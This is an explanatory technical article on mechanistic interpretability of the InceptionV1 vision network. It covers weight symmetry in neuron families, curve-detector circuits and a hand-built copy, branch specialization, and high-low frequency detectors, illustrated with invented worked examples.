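For a rotation, the map of weights must also rotate, because rotating the image moves the activation of a at offset p to the neuron T(a) at the rotated offset. If the weights move in the same way, T(b) sums the same products that b summed before, so it responds to the rotated image as b did to the original.

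Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 follows this rule only approximately. Some families have missing members, and a neuron may be wired slightly differently from the rest of its family. Exact agreement would be impossible for most rotations anyway, because a square grid of weights lines up with itself only when turned by a multiple of 90 degrees. Their evidence for InceptionV1 consists of diagrams of selected weights, not an average error over whole families.

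Bökman and Kahl looked for the rule systematically in other networks, but only for mirror images. They trained a small classifier, VGG11, with a penalty for producing different outputs for a photograph and its mirror image. In its first layer, nearly every filter was either symmetric or matched another filter's mirror image. With ordinary training that included flipped photographs, these matches were less exact.

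They also showed that a network can respond consistently to transformed images without symmetry in every layer. If an important feature always appears in several orientations within the same image, detecting it in one orientation is enough. A missing family member is therefore not necessarily a defect, although it is still an exception to the rule.

A later method tests families without anyone sorting neurons by eye. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a model on mixed3b that learns a dictionary of features, each a combination of neurons. From the activations for one image, it has to predict the activations for 32 versions of that image: 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip. The similarity of two features is their best match under any of these transformations:

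Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g(fⱼ))

Features grouped by this score formed clusters that largely corresponded to the hand-made families. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched after half a turn. This supports the idea that the families are more than a convenient way to sort features, but the method analyzes activations rather than weights. Gorton left changes of hue for later work, so the result provides little evidence about the color families.

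### From color contrast to center-surround

Olah and colleagues traced some color center-surround neurons to green-purple contrast detectors in the layer below. In an idealized version with four contrast detectors, geometry determines where each one should excite the center-surround neuron. For example, at the left edge of a green spot on a purple background, purple is on the left and green is on the right.

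| Contrast detector | Where it excites the green-center neuron | Where it excites the purple-center neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Purple left, green right | Left | Right |
| Purple above, green below | Above | Below |
| Green left, purple right | Right | Left |
| Green above, purple below | Below | Above |

The excitatory region rotates with the contrast detector. Every direction contributes equally, so the output has no orientation even though its inputs do. The high-low frequency detectors follow the reverse pattern, in which unoriented inputs produce oriented neurons.

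The two columns of the table are also related. As in conv2d0, shifting a contrast detector's hue by 180° is the same as rotating it by 180°:

(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°)

A center-surround neuron doesn't have this property, since rotating it changes nothing, while shifting its hue by 180° turns a green center into a purple one. The rule for weights therefore predicts that when both families shift hue by 180°, the purple-center neuron uses each contrast detector on the opposite side from the green-center neuron. The table shows this exchange. If the maps for two such center-surround neurons did not swap sides, their weights would be inconsistent with their labels.

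A similar arrangement without color produces the small circle detector in conv2d2. Line-like detectors from conv2d1 excite it where their lines are perpendicular to the radius, as on the rim of a circle. Another neuron detects lines that spread out from a point, and the line-like detectors excite it where their lines run along the radius.

### From color contrast to lines

A line in a photograph often separates two differently colored regions. Olah and colleagues found that color contrast across a line excites the corresponding line detector, while contrast along the line inhibits it. For example, an orange region above a blue one excites a horizontal line detector, while an orange region to the left of a blue one inhibits it.

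If Δ is the angle between the line and the boundary of the two colors, a simple formula with this shape is

w(Δ) = cos(2Δ)

The weight is +1 when the boundary runs along the line, 0 at 45° and −1 when it crosses the line at a right angle. The formula is only an illustration, but the labels "line" and "color contrast" imply that the weights should repeat after half a turn, for two reasons. A line looks the same after half a turn, so rotating a contrast detector that far should not change its weight to the line detector. The line detector also responds equally to all hues, and shifting a contrast detector's hues by 180° is equivalent to rotating it by half a turn, so the weight should again stay the same.

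### Black and white, and one hue after another

The black-and-white neurons of mixed3a compute roughly NOT (any color). Their negative weights show which inputs turn them off, and the bias determines how strong those inputs must be. A faint color that produces an input of 0.2 reduces the activation only to 0.8 with the bias of 1 from the earlier example, but would reduce it to zero with a bias of 0.1. These neurons also fire for anything their inputs fail to detect, which could include a hue that none of the inputs covers.

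InceptionV1 also combines a group of black-and-white neurons with a group of general color neurons to make oriented detectors for gray on one side and color on the other. The next step combines these into neurons for a gray center surrounded by color, or the reverse. The neuron 3b:208 detects a black-and-white center, and its five strongest inputs from mixed3a are all detectors that compare black and white with color. Expanded weights from conv2d2 make the combined effect of these inputs easier to read, showing that 3b:208 responds to an absence of color in the middle. For 3b:345, though, expanding the weights hid an important connection.

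Center-surround neurons in one layer also feed center-surround neurons in the next. In the example Olah and colleagues chose, a neuron excites the one with the same hue and inhibits those with slightly different hues, while its weights to neurons with very different hues are near zero. In earlier layers, neurons with very different hues inhibit each other. The researchers suggest that later layers have already separated very different hues, so inhibition concentrates on hues that are still easy to confuse.

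In an invented example, each layer has six neurons that respond to hues 60° apart. The weight between two neurons is 1 if they have the same hue, −0.5 if their hues are neighbors and 0 otherwise. A green center produces an activation of 1 in the green neuron and 0.6 in both neighbors. In the next layer, the green neuron receives 1 − 0.5 · (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.4, and each neighbor receives 0.6 − 0.5 · 1 = 0.1. The second layer is more selective, since the neighbors' response has fallen from 60% of the green neuron's to 25%. Each weight depends only on the difference between two hues, so six numbers determine all 36 connections.

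### Does regular wiring imply one meaning?

Regular wiring makes it less likely that the labels are mistaken. If a supposed horizontal line detector responded to some unrelated texture, there would be no obvious reason for color contrasts of every hue to excite it across a horizontal line and inhibit it along one. People assigned the labels mainly from pictures of individual neurons, yet the labels predict the signs and positions of many weights. Interference weights would not usually produce such an orderly pattern either, at least if they behave as they did in the small models.

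But the symmetry rule only tests whether the members of a family resemble each other, so it can't rule out a second function that they all share. Suppose every line detector also responded to fur lying at a fixed angle to its preferred line. If the wiring for fur rotated from one detector to the next along with the wiring for lines, the weights would still satisfy the rule, even though every neuron in the family had two functions.

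A second function could also come from small weights that are easy to overlook. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the curve detectors' main weights that anything else makes them fire, but acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Textures are the most worrying case because they can fill the whole receptive field. A shape that uses 5 of the 25 positions, with a weight of 2 and an activation of 1 at each, contributes 10 to the pre-activation. Four fur neurons with the same activation and weights of only 0.1 at all 25 positions also contribute 4 × 25 × 0.1 = 10, but someone who looked only at the largest weights would miss them.

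The choice of examples limits the claim further. Olah and colleagues say they selected the hue neurons, and four curve detectors in a similar diagram, to keep the circuits simple. Other color neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. Selecting examples can make a pattern look more significant than it is. Suppose a pattern requires 12 particular signs in the connections of six pairs of neurons. Random signs would match it once in 4,096 attempts on average, but there are 38,760 ways to choose six pairs from 20, so checking every combination would find about nine matches by chance. The researchers chose neurons by hue and for clarity, not by such a search, and the real circuits also have spatial patterns that random signs would not produce. Even so, their examples are good evidence that regular circuits exist in InceptionV1 but poor evidence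 of how common they are.

The online catalogue reduces this problem because readers can inspect any neuron's 50 strongest connections to each neighboring layer. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 80% of early vision. That would leave roughly 200 of the 1,056 neurons unexplained, which makes any connection to one of them hard to interpret.

Editing the weights would test a circuit more directly. In the same talk, Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. For the color circuits, an experimenter could set the weights from contrast detectors to a line detector to zero. The line detector should then respond less to a boundary between orange and blue of equal brightness, but almost as strongly as before to a black line on white paper.

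## How curve detectors are computed, and a hand-built copy

The curve detectors of mixed3b are only five layers from the pixels, so the Circuits team could trace how the network computes them and then try to rebuild the computation from scratch. *Curve Circuits*, published in January 2021, covers both efforts. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter describes a short chain in which Gabor filters form "proto-lines", and proto-lines form lines and early curves, which together form the ten curve detectors. At each step, a neuron excites the next shape along that shape's tangent, the direction of the line or curve at each point.

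### From edges to early curves

The Gabor filters of conv2d0 respond to short edges, and the complex Gabors of conv2d1 combine their outputs so that polarity and exact position matter less. The proto-lines appear to be the most line-like of these neurons. The Circuits team found that edge detectors in conv2d1 also receive inhibition from Gabor filters perpendicular to them, so a vertical-edge detector becomes less active when horizontal edges appear in the same place.

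A line detector in conv2d2 has a 3×3 window over the proto-lines. It needs to distinguish a single line from a texture of parallel stripes. The team found that it seems to do this through weak inhibition from parallel lines on either side. In an invented example, a horizontal proto-line has a weight of +2 at each position in the middle row and −1 at each position in the other two rows. A single line through the middle contributes 3 × 2 = 6. Stripes that activate the proto-line at all nine positions contribute 6 − 6 = 0.

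For a tiny curve, the proto-lines at the two ends of the row must be slightly tilted in opposite directions. The tilt is small because a conv2d2 neuron covers such a small part of the image. Olah and colleagues give about 60 pixels as the typical radius of the curves that excite the detectors in mixed3b. Over a width of w pixels, an arc of radius r departs from a straight line by

r − √(r² − (w/2)²)

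The table applies this formula to an arc with a radius of 60 pixels.

| Layer | Neurons in the circuit | Width covered, pixels | Departure from a straight line, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | 7 | 0.1 |
| conv2d1 | Complex Gabors and proto-lines | 11 | 0.3 |
| conv2d2 | Lines and tiny curves | 19 | 0.8 |
| mixed3a | Early curves | up to 43 | 4 |
| mixed3b | Curves | up to 75 | 13 |

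The 5×5 branch of mixed3a contains no curve neurons, and the other branches cover at most 43 pixels. The 5×5 window of mixed3b adds 32 pixels because neighboring positions are 8 pixels apart. The network can therefore distinguish large curves from lines only by combining many small pieces over a wider area, mainly in the last two steps.

### From early curves to curve detectors

The weights from an early curve detector in mixed3a to the mixed3b detector with the same orientation form a 5×5 map. Olah and colleagues found that strong positive weights in this map trace the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The early detector therefore excites the later detector wherever it responds to a short piece of curve that lies along the longer curve. The early detector with the opposite orientation, whose curve bends the other way, inhibits the later detector at every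 point along the same path.

If the two orientations are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on one side of the curve, where the early detector is better aligned. A simple formula reproduces this pattern:

w(p) = cos(φ − τ(p)) · exp(−d(p)² / 2s²)

Here φ is the orientation of the early detector, τ(p) is the direction of the target curve near position p, d(p) is the distance from p to that curve, and s sets the width of the band of weights. Both angles range over 360°, so curves that bend in opposite directions differ by 180°.

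Suppose the target curve has a radius of 60 pixels and an orientation of 0° in the middle. Between the middle of the window and its edge, 16 pixels away, the direction of the curve changes by about 15°. The formula gives these weights for positions exactly on the curve:

| Orientation of the early detector | One end | Middle | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 36° | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
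| 180° | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.96 |

The formula is only an illustration. Olah and colleagues chose their four-curve example for its clean weights and evenly spaced detectors. In that example, early detectors a quarter turn away also inhibit the later detector, whereas the formula gives them a weight of zero in the middle. However, *Zoom In* reports the tangent pattern for every pair of early and later curve detectors with similar orientations, not just the clearest examples, though it does not measure how closely each pair follows the pattern.

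The inhibition can also explain why the curve detectors in mixed3b lack the echo found in those in mixed3a. In the invented example below, S is an early detector with the same orientation as the later detector, O is an early detector with the opposite orientation, and L is a line detector. S and O each respond to the other's curve at 40% of their maximum. The later detector's pre-activation is S − O + L/2 − 2.

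| Stimulus | S | O | L | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred curve | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Straight line along the tangent | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Opposite curve | 4 | 10 | 4 | −6 |

The opposite curve excites S a little but excites O much more, so the echo disappears. The straight line excites S and O equally, so only the line detector's contribution remains. This resembles the behavior of 3b:379, which responds weakly to straight edges and has strongly negative pre-activations for curves at the wrong orientation. Here, the weak response to edges comes from an input that also helps detect curves, so it doesn't require a separate function.

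### From curves to circles and evolutes

Later layers combine curves much as the curve detectors combine their own inputs. An arc that bulges to the left looks like an opening parenthesis, a circle looks like ( ), and an evolute looks like ) (. A detector for left-bulging arcs should therefore excite a circle detector when the arc is on the left of the circle detector's window, and an evolute detector when the arc is on the right of the evolute detector's window. The same pattern, rotated, holds for the other orientations, so circle and evolute detectors respond to the whole arrangement and have no preferred orientation.

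Olah and colleagues found this arrangement at three scales, with the same general pattern of weights each time. Small curve detectors in conv2d2 combine into a small circle detector in mixed3a, curve detectors in mixed3a combine into a medium evolute detector in mixed3b, and curve detectors in mixed3b combine into large circle and evolute detectors in mixed4a.

These circuits also show why removing the echoes could be useful. If a circle detector simply added the responses of early curve detectors with a 40% echo, an evolute would excite it 40% as much as a circle would. If the curve detectors had no echo, the evolute would not excite it at all.

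Other neurons that use the curve detectors respond to spirals and to curved surfaces in three dimensions. Olah and colleagues count these uses as evidence that the detectors represent curves. The argument has some force, since a neuron that mainly detected clocks would be a strange input to a spiral detector. But a neuron's largest outgoing weights show only its main uses. A fur detector in a later layer could use the same curve detectors through smaller weights, and the circle and spiral detectors would still work.

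### Why short perpendicular lines also excite curve detectors

Curve detectors have a weak preference for short perpendicular lines, which the Circuits team called "combing". When the team tried to use the detectors to trace curves in photographs, combing added unwanted perpendicular lines to the traced curves.

The team considered several explanations for the preference for perpendicular lines but had no clear favorite. Many curved objects in photographs have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around the rim of a clock, so the preference could help the network recognize common curves. It could also let later layers use the curve detectors to detect fur. Finally, because curves at the wrong orientation inhibit these neurons, they may respond more strongly to a sharp difference in orientation between the curve and its surroundings, which perpendicular lines provide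 more of than a plain background does.

The team's last explanation is that combing is a side effect of a shortcut for inhibiting curve detectors. A curve detector needs some inhibition from parallel lines beside the curve, or it would respond to any striped texture. This inhibition can come from a direct negative weight from a neuron that detects the parallel lines, or from a neuron that already excites the curve detector and becomes less active when there are parallel lines. The edge detectors of conv2d1 suit the second method because perpendicular lines inhibit them.

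For example, suppose a curve runs horizontally and a vertical-edge neuron has the activation

V = max(0, 2 − h + v)

where h and v are the strengths of the horizontal and vertical lines beside the curve. The table compares a weight of +1 from V to the curve detector with a direct weight of −1 from the horizontal lines. The numbers show the change in the curve detector's pre-activation relative to a curve on a plain background.

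| Beside the curve | Change through V | Change with direct inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Weak horizontal lines, h = 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Moderate horizontal lines, h = 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Strong horizontal lines, h = 5 | −2 | −5 |
| Weak vertical lines, v = 1 | +1 | 0 |

Routing the inhibition through V limits it, because a neuron's contribution cannot fall below zero, so strong stripes can't completely suppress the response to a clear curve. This route also requires no additional neuron. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that vertical lines excite the curve detector, as the team observed.

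The team saw combing in line detectors and basically every other shape feature built from lines, including in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. This weakens the fur explanation, since fur should matter much less for recognizing kitchens and beaches than for telling dog breeds apart. Wheels and clocks would more naturally explain combing in curves than in straight lines. A cause in the early layers, such as the shortcut, fits the observations better because it would affect every shape that later layers build from lines. The contrast explanation fits them too, because the surroundings of a straight line could also run in a different direction.

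Editing the weights to remove the excitation from perpendicular edges could help decide between the explanations. If the shortcut explanation is right, the detector should become worse at distinguishing single curves from striped textures. If combing exists only because wheels have spokes, responses to stripes should hardly change, while responses to wheels should fall. The team thought editing the curve circuits could remove combing, although their aim was to trace curves more cleanly.

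### Why curve neurons share a branch

Voss and colleagues suggest in *Branch Specialization* that a feedback loop during training causes clusters such as the curve-related neurons in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. The first part of a branch benefits from features that the second part can use, and the second part more easily develops features that it can build from those in the first. The first few curve detectors to start forming therefore make it easier for others to form in the same branch.

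The bottleneck gives neurons with similar inputs a further reason to share a branch. In the illustrative formula for the weights, the term that depends on orientation separates into two parts:

cos(φ − τ) = cos φ · cos τ + sin φ · sin τ

The first factor in each product depends only on the early detector, and the second depends only on the later detector and the position. The later curve detectors can therefore all be computed from the same two weighted sums of the early curve detectors. Because the bottleneck has a ReLU, the network must represent the positive and negative parts of each sum separately, which takes four neurons. An idealized family of any size could use only four of the 32 bottleneck neurons. A curve detector in a different branch would need its own copy of these sums. The real weights aren't this smooth and probably require more than four neurons.

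The tiny probability that Voss's team gave for this clustering assumes that each neuron lands in a branch independently of the others, but the feedback loop implies that their placements are linked. The figure therefore rules out random placement but does little to explain why the neurons cluster, or why they do so in this branch.

Evidence from other networks suggests that branches follow divisions that form even without them. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches to train it on two graphics processors. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and low-frequency color detectors in the other, and the same division appeared when researchers retrained the network. InceptionV1's first layers have no branches, but their connections separate by color and apparently by coarseness, so Voss's team predicted that a network with more than two branches would divide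 its neurons by both. They trained a small ImageNet model with four branches in the first layer, and the prediction seemed to hold. One branch specialized in fine black-and-white patterns, one in medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, one in medium color patterns and one in coarse color patterns.

A later paper, *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022), gives a theoretical account of how gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights in training, produces specialized branches. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) used sparse autoencoders and found specialization in the 5×5 branches of mixed4a to mixed4e. After mixed4a, these branches specialized mostly in features related to animals.

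### A copy with hand-set weights

The Circuits team tested their account of the curve detectors by building a second network. Olah wrote the original version, and Cammarata expanded it for *Curve Circuits*. Olah says a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with curve detectors. According to Shah's Alignment Newsletter, the program set around 50,000 weights by rules, without reference to the original network. Going by its filter sizes, InceptionV1 has about 675,000 weights in its first five layers, which also compute everything else in the catalogue.

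The program followed the rules of the circuit described above. It built families of rotated copies and gave the neurons of one family positive weights along the tangents of the shapes in the next. Each family needed only one pattern, because the program could rotate it to produce the others.

Ten early and ten later curve detectors are connected by 100 maps of 25 weights each. If, apart from a rotation, each map depends only on the angle between its two detectors, there are ten different maps. Mirror symmetry reduces these to six, because a detector 36° to the left should have the mirror image of the weights for one 36° to the right. Shah estimates that symmetry reduces the amount to understand in the whole circuit by a factor of about 50, from 50,000 weights to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 separate values.

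The team compared the hand-built neurons with the originals by showing both the same drawn curves. *Curve Circuits* reports that the copies approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations. But unlike the originals, the copies were not robust to changes in color and texture.

Cammarata also studied how shape neurons in successive layers take in increasingly sophisticated information about texture and other surface properties. For example, line detectors receive input from color contrast neurons. The rules for the hand-built copy left out such inputs and used only lines and curves, so the copy could match the original on simple drawings but miss many curves in photographs.

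### Sufficient, but not necessarily complete

The hand-built copy shows that lines and early curves, wired along the tangent, are enough to produce roughly the tuning the team measured. Building it was a demanding test of their understanding because a missing step usually makes a program fail, whereas it can go unnoticed in a written description. Copying the original weights would have been much less informative, since that can be done without understanding them.

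The main evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same method as the hand-built copy comes from its weights, which have the tangent pattern and the inhibition between opposite curves. The copy shows that this wiring is enough to detect curves. A working copy alone would not show that the network uses this method, because an engineer who had never seen the network could write a curve-detecting program whose responses to drawn curves might be similar.

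Even together, they do not show that the network does only this. The response of an original curve neuron to an image x can be written as

original(x) = copy(x) + remainder(x)

The difference between the responses of the original neurons and the hand-built copy is small on drawn curves, but it could still be large on fur. It includes the contribution of many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand. The copy was built only to detect curves, so we can't tell from its agreement with the original on curves whether the original also has a second function.

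Comparing the two neurons' responses to random photographs would test this more directly. A correlation of 0.9, for example, would mean that the copy accounts for 81% of the variance in the original's responses. But a poor match would be hard to interpret, because the copy is weak with color and texture. Researchers would have to check whether the photographs that the copy predicts worst contain curves it missed or something other than curves that excites the original.

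It would also be possible to test whether the copies can do the original neurons' job inside InceptionV1. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, notes that curve circuits are not end-to-end circuits, because they lead to a neuron rather than to the network's answer. Replacing the original neurons with copies would connect the two. If A is the network's accuracy with the original neurons, A₀ its accuracy with those neurons set to zero and A₁ its accuracy with the copies in their place, the copies recover a share of

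(A₁ − A₀) / (A − A₀)

of the lost accuracy. With invented accuracies of 70%, 68% and 69%, the share would be one half. Neither Olah's slides nor the Alignment Newsletter reports such a figure. A high share would show that later layers can use the copies almost as well as the originals. Even then, a rare second function might remain hidden, because it could affect too few photographs to change the accuracy noticeably.

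*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examines what justifies the connections chosen for a circuit diagram, such as the one for the car detector, and how much of the original neuron's behavior the simplified circuit preserves. Its method starts with the trained network rather than hand-set weights, automatically removes connections, and measures how well the chosen feature survives at different levels of sparsity. Applied to a curve detector, this method could show how much of its response to photographs depends on the tangent wiring and how much on the small weights that the hand-built copy omits.

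## High-low frequency detectors under the same tests

Curve detectors were in one respect an easy test, because people expected a vision system to have them. Neuroscientists had already found cells in animals that respond to curves, and it is easy to guess how a network could build a curve detector from edges. To understand much of the rest of a network, researchers also need to be able to explain neurons they did not expect to find.

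*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and three colleagues, applies the same methods to a family nobody had predicted. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or smooth one on the other. The name refers to spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance, which is high in sharply focused feathers and low in a blurred lawn.

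Olah and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors confusing at first but later considered them simple and elegant. They wrote in *Zoom In* that all seven of their arguments about curve detectors could be applied to these neurons with some adjustments. Schubert's team published only some of those seven arguments, and studied weak responses much less closely than the Circuits team had for the curve detector 3b:379.

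| Test | Curve detectors of mixed3b | High-low frequency detectors of mixed3a |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images with a diversity term | Always contain a curve | Always contain a change of frequency |
| Photographs | The full range of responses of 3b:379 | The strongest responses of 3a:136 |
| Labels assigned without seeing activations | More than 800 images | None reported |
| Rotated photographs | Whole family | None reported |
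| Drawn stimuli | Orientation, curvature, fill and color | Orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies |
| Weights from earlier layers | Mostly from oriented neurons | Mostly from unoriented texture neurons |
| Hand-built copy | Yes | None reported |

### Optimized images and photographs

The optimized images for all these neurons have a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, at a different angle for each neuron. Schubert's team also optimized a batch of images for 3a:136 with a diversity term. Every image still had the change in frequency, but other patterns varied along the boundary, probably outside the area that strongly affects the neuron. The team was "reasonably confident" that a second stimulus would have shown up. As with the curve detectors, the search could still have missed a weak one.

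Oddly, the fine side of these images is always green and magenta. The team found a possible reason in the layer below, where bright greens and magentas slightly activate some of the neurons that detect fine texture. The high-low frequency detectors may therefore respond slightly more strongly to these colors.

In photographs, 3a:136 often responds most strongly to a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. These examples don't show whether the neuron detects the change in frequency or the edge of the object, because the two coincide. The neuron also responds to watermark text and to the place where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, and these examples separate the two better. Schubert's team concluded that these neurons are not the same as boundary detectors. The watermark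 supports this better than the MP3 player, since the edge of a screen is still a boundary between two parts.

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) provide an outside check in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They collected the 0.001% of ImageNet photographs that most excite the high-low frequency detectors, and did the same for 57 neurons in a later layer of InceptionV1 that detect boundaries or curves. They then trained linear probes on the activations of a different network, ResNet-18, to tell the two sets apart. A linear probe is a simple classifier that adds up activations with learned weights. The probes were right about 75–90% of the time, depending on the ResNet-18 layer.

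If the high-low frequency detectors were ordinary boundary detectors, the two sets should have been hard to distinguish. However, the validation set had only 20 images, and a score of 17 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 95%. A probe can also use any difference between the sets, so its success does not show that it used frequency.

Konz and colleagues found that they needed this very strict threshold to get photographs in which the change of frequency was clearly present. Weaker responses may often come from something else. But the researchers ranked each photograph by its strongest response at any position, so a weaker response could also come from a small patch where the frequency does change, which a person looking at the whole picture overlooks. Sampling crops from the full range of activations, as the Circuits team did for 3b:379, would help to distinguish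 these explanations.

### Drawn textures

Schubert's team next drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that a neuron's preferred orientation did not depend on one particular pair of textures. As the ratio approaches 1, the two sides become alike, and a neuron that depends on a change in frequency should stop responding.

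Each neuron clearly preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered all 360°. The full range is necessary because rotating such an image by 180° swaps its fine and coarse sides. If the fifteen preferred orientations were evenly spaced, they would be 24° apart, compared with 36° for ten curve detectors.

The drawings contain no objects or blurred backgrounds, so they show that a change of frequency is enough to excite the neurons. Like the drawn curves, they give little evidence that nothing else excites the neurons.

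### Where the orientation comes from

A neuron that responds to a frequency change in one direction could get this preference from its inputs or from the way it combines them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* presents both as hypotheses about conv2d2, the layer below.

Under the "equivariant→equivariant" hypothesis, conv2d2 already contains neurons that detect oriented changes in frequency. In the extreme case, a mixed3a neuron would pass on the response of one of them. In a more moderate version, it would combine several into a larger, more reliable detector, much as the curve detectors in mixed3b build on the early curve detectors in mixed3a.

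Under the "invariant→equivariant" hypothesis, the neurons in conv2d2 detect fine or coarse texture at any orientation. The later neuron's orientation comes only from where each input excites or inhibits it.

The two hypotheses predict different weight maps. For example, a detector might respond to fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right. An input that already detects this vertical transition should excite the detector along a vertical stripe down the middle of the map, where the transition lies. An input that detects only fine texture should instead excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right.

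The weights into 3a:110 fit the second prediction. Most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 either excite the neuron on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. The other high-low frequency detectors show the same pattern at other angles. The team was surprised to find the same two groups of inputs throughout the family. One group appears to detect fine textures in general, and the other coarse ones.

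This is good evidence for the invariant→equivariant hypothesis, since a single detector could have its preference without sharing inputs with the others. Olah and colleagues say this is probably the simplest form of equivariant circuit, because only the output neurons have an orientation and the map of weights rotates with them.

Schubert's team also noticed that the weights in each column of a map tend to follow the proportions 1, 2, 1, as in the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in images. A Sobel filter for vertical edges has these weights:

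| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Center | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The filter responds to brightness where a bright area on the left meets a dark area on the right. Applying the same weights to a map of how fine the texture is gives a response where fine texture meets coarse, so a high-low frequency detector is in this sense an edge detector for texture.

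### Splitting the weights into two factors

The team had found the two groups of inputs by looking at maps. To check them, it used a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights as a sum of a few simple patterns. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, define the one-sided form as follows. For a matrix M and a chosen number of factors r, find a matrix U with r columns and a matrix V with r rows that minimize

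‖M − UV‖², with every entry of V at least 0

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For the high-low frequency detectors, each column of M can hold the weights from one neuron of conv2d2, with one row for each position in each detector's map. A column of U is then a spatial pattern of excitation and inhibition, and V gives the amount of each pattern in each neuron's weights. The team required these amounts to be positive but allowed the spatial patterns to have either sign.

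In an invented example, one detector has only two positions and receives input from four neurons. Neurons p and q detect fine texture, and r and s detect coarse texture.

| Position | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Right | −4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Two factors reproduce this table exactly:

| Factor | Left | Right | Amount in p | in q | in r | in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
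| 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

For example, the weight of r on the left is 0 · 1 + 3 · (−1) = −3. The factorization sorted the neurons into two groups without any information about what they detect. Gillis and Kumar note that the columns of U can serve as cluster centers and the entries of V as indicators of cluster membership.

The example also shows how the method can create a pair of factors. If negative amounts were allowed, factor 1 alone would be enough, with amounts of 4, 2, −3 and −1. Gillis and Kumar prove that the non-negative version needs one more factor than the unrestricted version, except when some plane through the origin has all the nonzero columns of M strictly on one side. In the example, the columns for p and r point in opposite directions, so no such plane exists.

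When Schubert's team factorized the weights from conv2d2 to six of the fifteen detectors, the two spatial patterns were almost exact opposites, with one factor exciting a detector wherever the other inhibits it. The weights therefore lie close to a single axis. Because the method doesn't allow negative amounts of a factor, it represents each end of that axis as a separate factor. It would produce the same kind of opposite pair for any family whose inputs vary mainly along one axis, even one unrelated to frequency. The symmetry shows that the wiring is simple, but the labels "fine" and "coarse" need separate evidence.

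The researcher also chooses the number of factors in advance, so asking for two will always produce two. A useful additional measure would be the share of the weights that they account for:

1 − ‖M − UV‖² / ‖M‖²

In the example, the two factors account for 100%, while the best single factor with non-negative amounts accounts for two thirds, because it can fit only p and q.

### What the factors respond to

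Schubert's team called the two combinations of neurons the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. An image optimized for the HF-factor shows generic fine texture, and one for the LF-factor shows coarse texture.

Either factor might still respond best to one particular fine or coarse pattern, so the team tested both on drawings. This time a single texture of varying frequency and rotation filled the stimulus. Its wavelength ranged from a tenth of the image's width to the full width. The responses depended on the frequency but varied little with rotation. After averaging over all rotations, the team found that the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, as predicted.

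This test is the best evidence for the labels, because the factorization used only weights and so did not guarantee that the resulting combinations would respond to frequency in drawings or largely ignore orientation. The test also supports the account of where the detectors' orientation comes from, which requires inputs without a strong orientation of their own.

Each factor combines several neurons. The five largest amounts in the HF-factor are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55, and those in the LF-factor run from 0.44 to 0.34. The fifth-largest amount is 59% of the largest in the HF-factor and 77% in the LF-factor. (Amounts are comparable only within a factor, because doubling all of them and halving the spatial pattern leaves the product unchanged.) "Fine texture" in conv2d2 is therefore better described as a combination of neurons than as a single neuron, even though each mixed3a detector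 built from it is a single neuron.

Using combinations has drawbacks. *Visualizing Weights* points out that factors no longer align with the network's activation functions, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and not on their sum. Factors can also have several meanings themselves, and describing every neuron in terms of its own factors makes it harder to understand the whole network.

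The opposite spatial patterns have a practical effect that a simplified detector can illustrate. Let H be 1 on a side with fine texture and L be 1 on a side with coarse texture, and 0 otherwise. The pre-activation is

H(left) − H(right) + L(right) − L(left)

| Left side | Right side | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 2 |
| Coarse | Fine | −2 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 |
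| Fine | Blank | 1 |
| Blank | Coarse | 1 |

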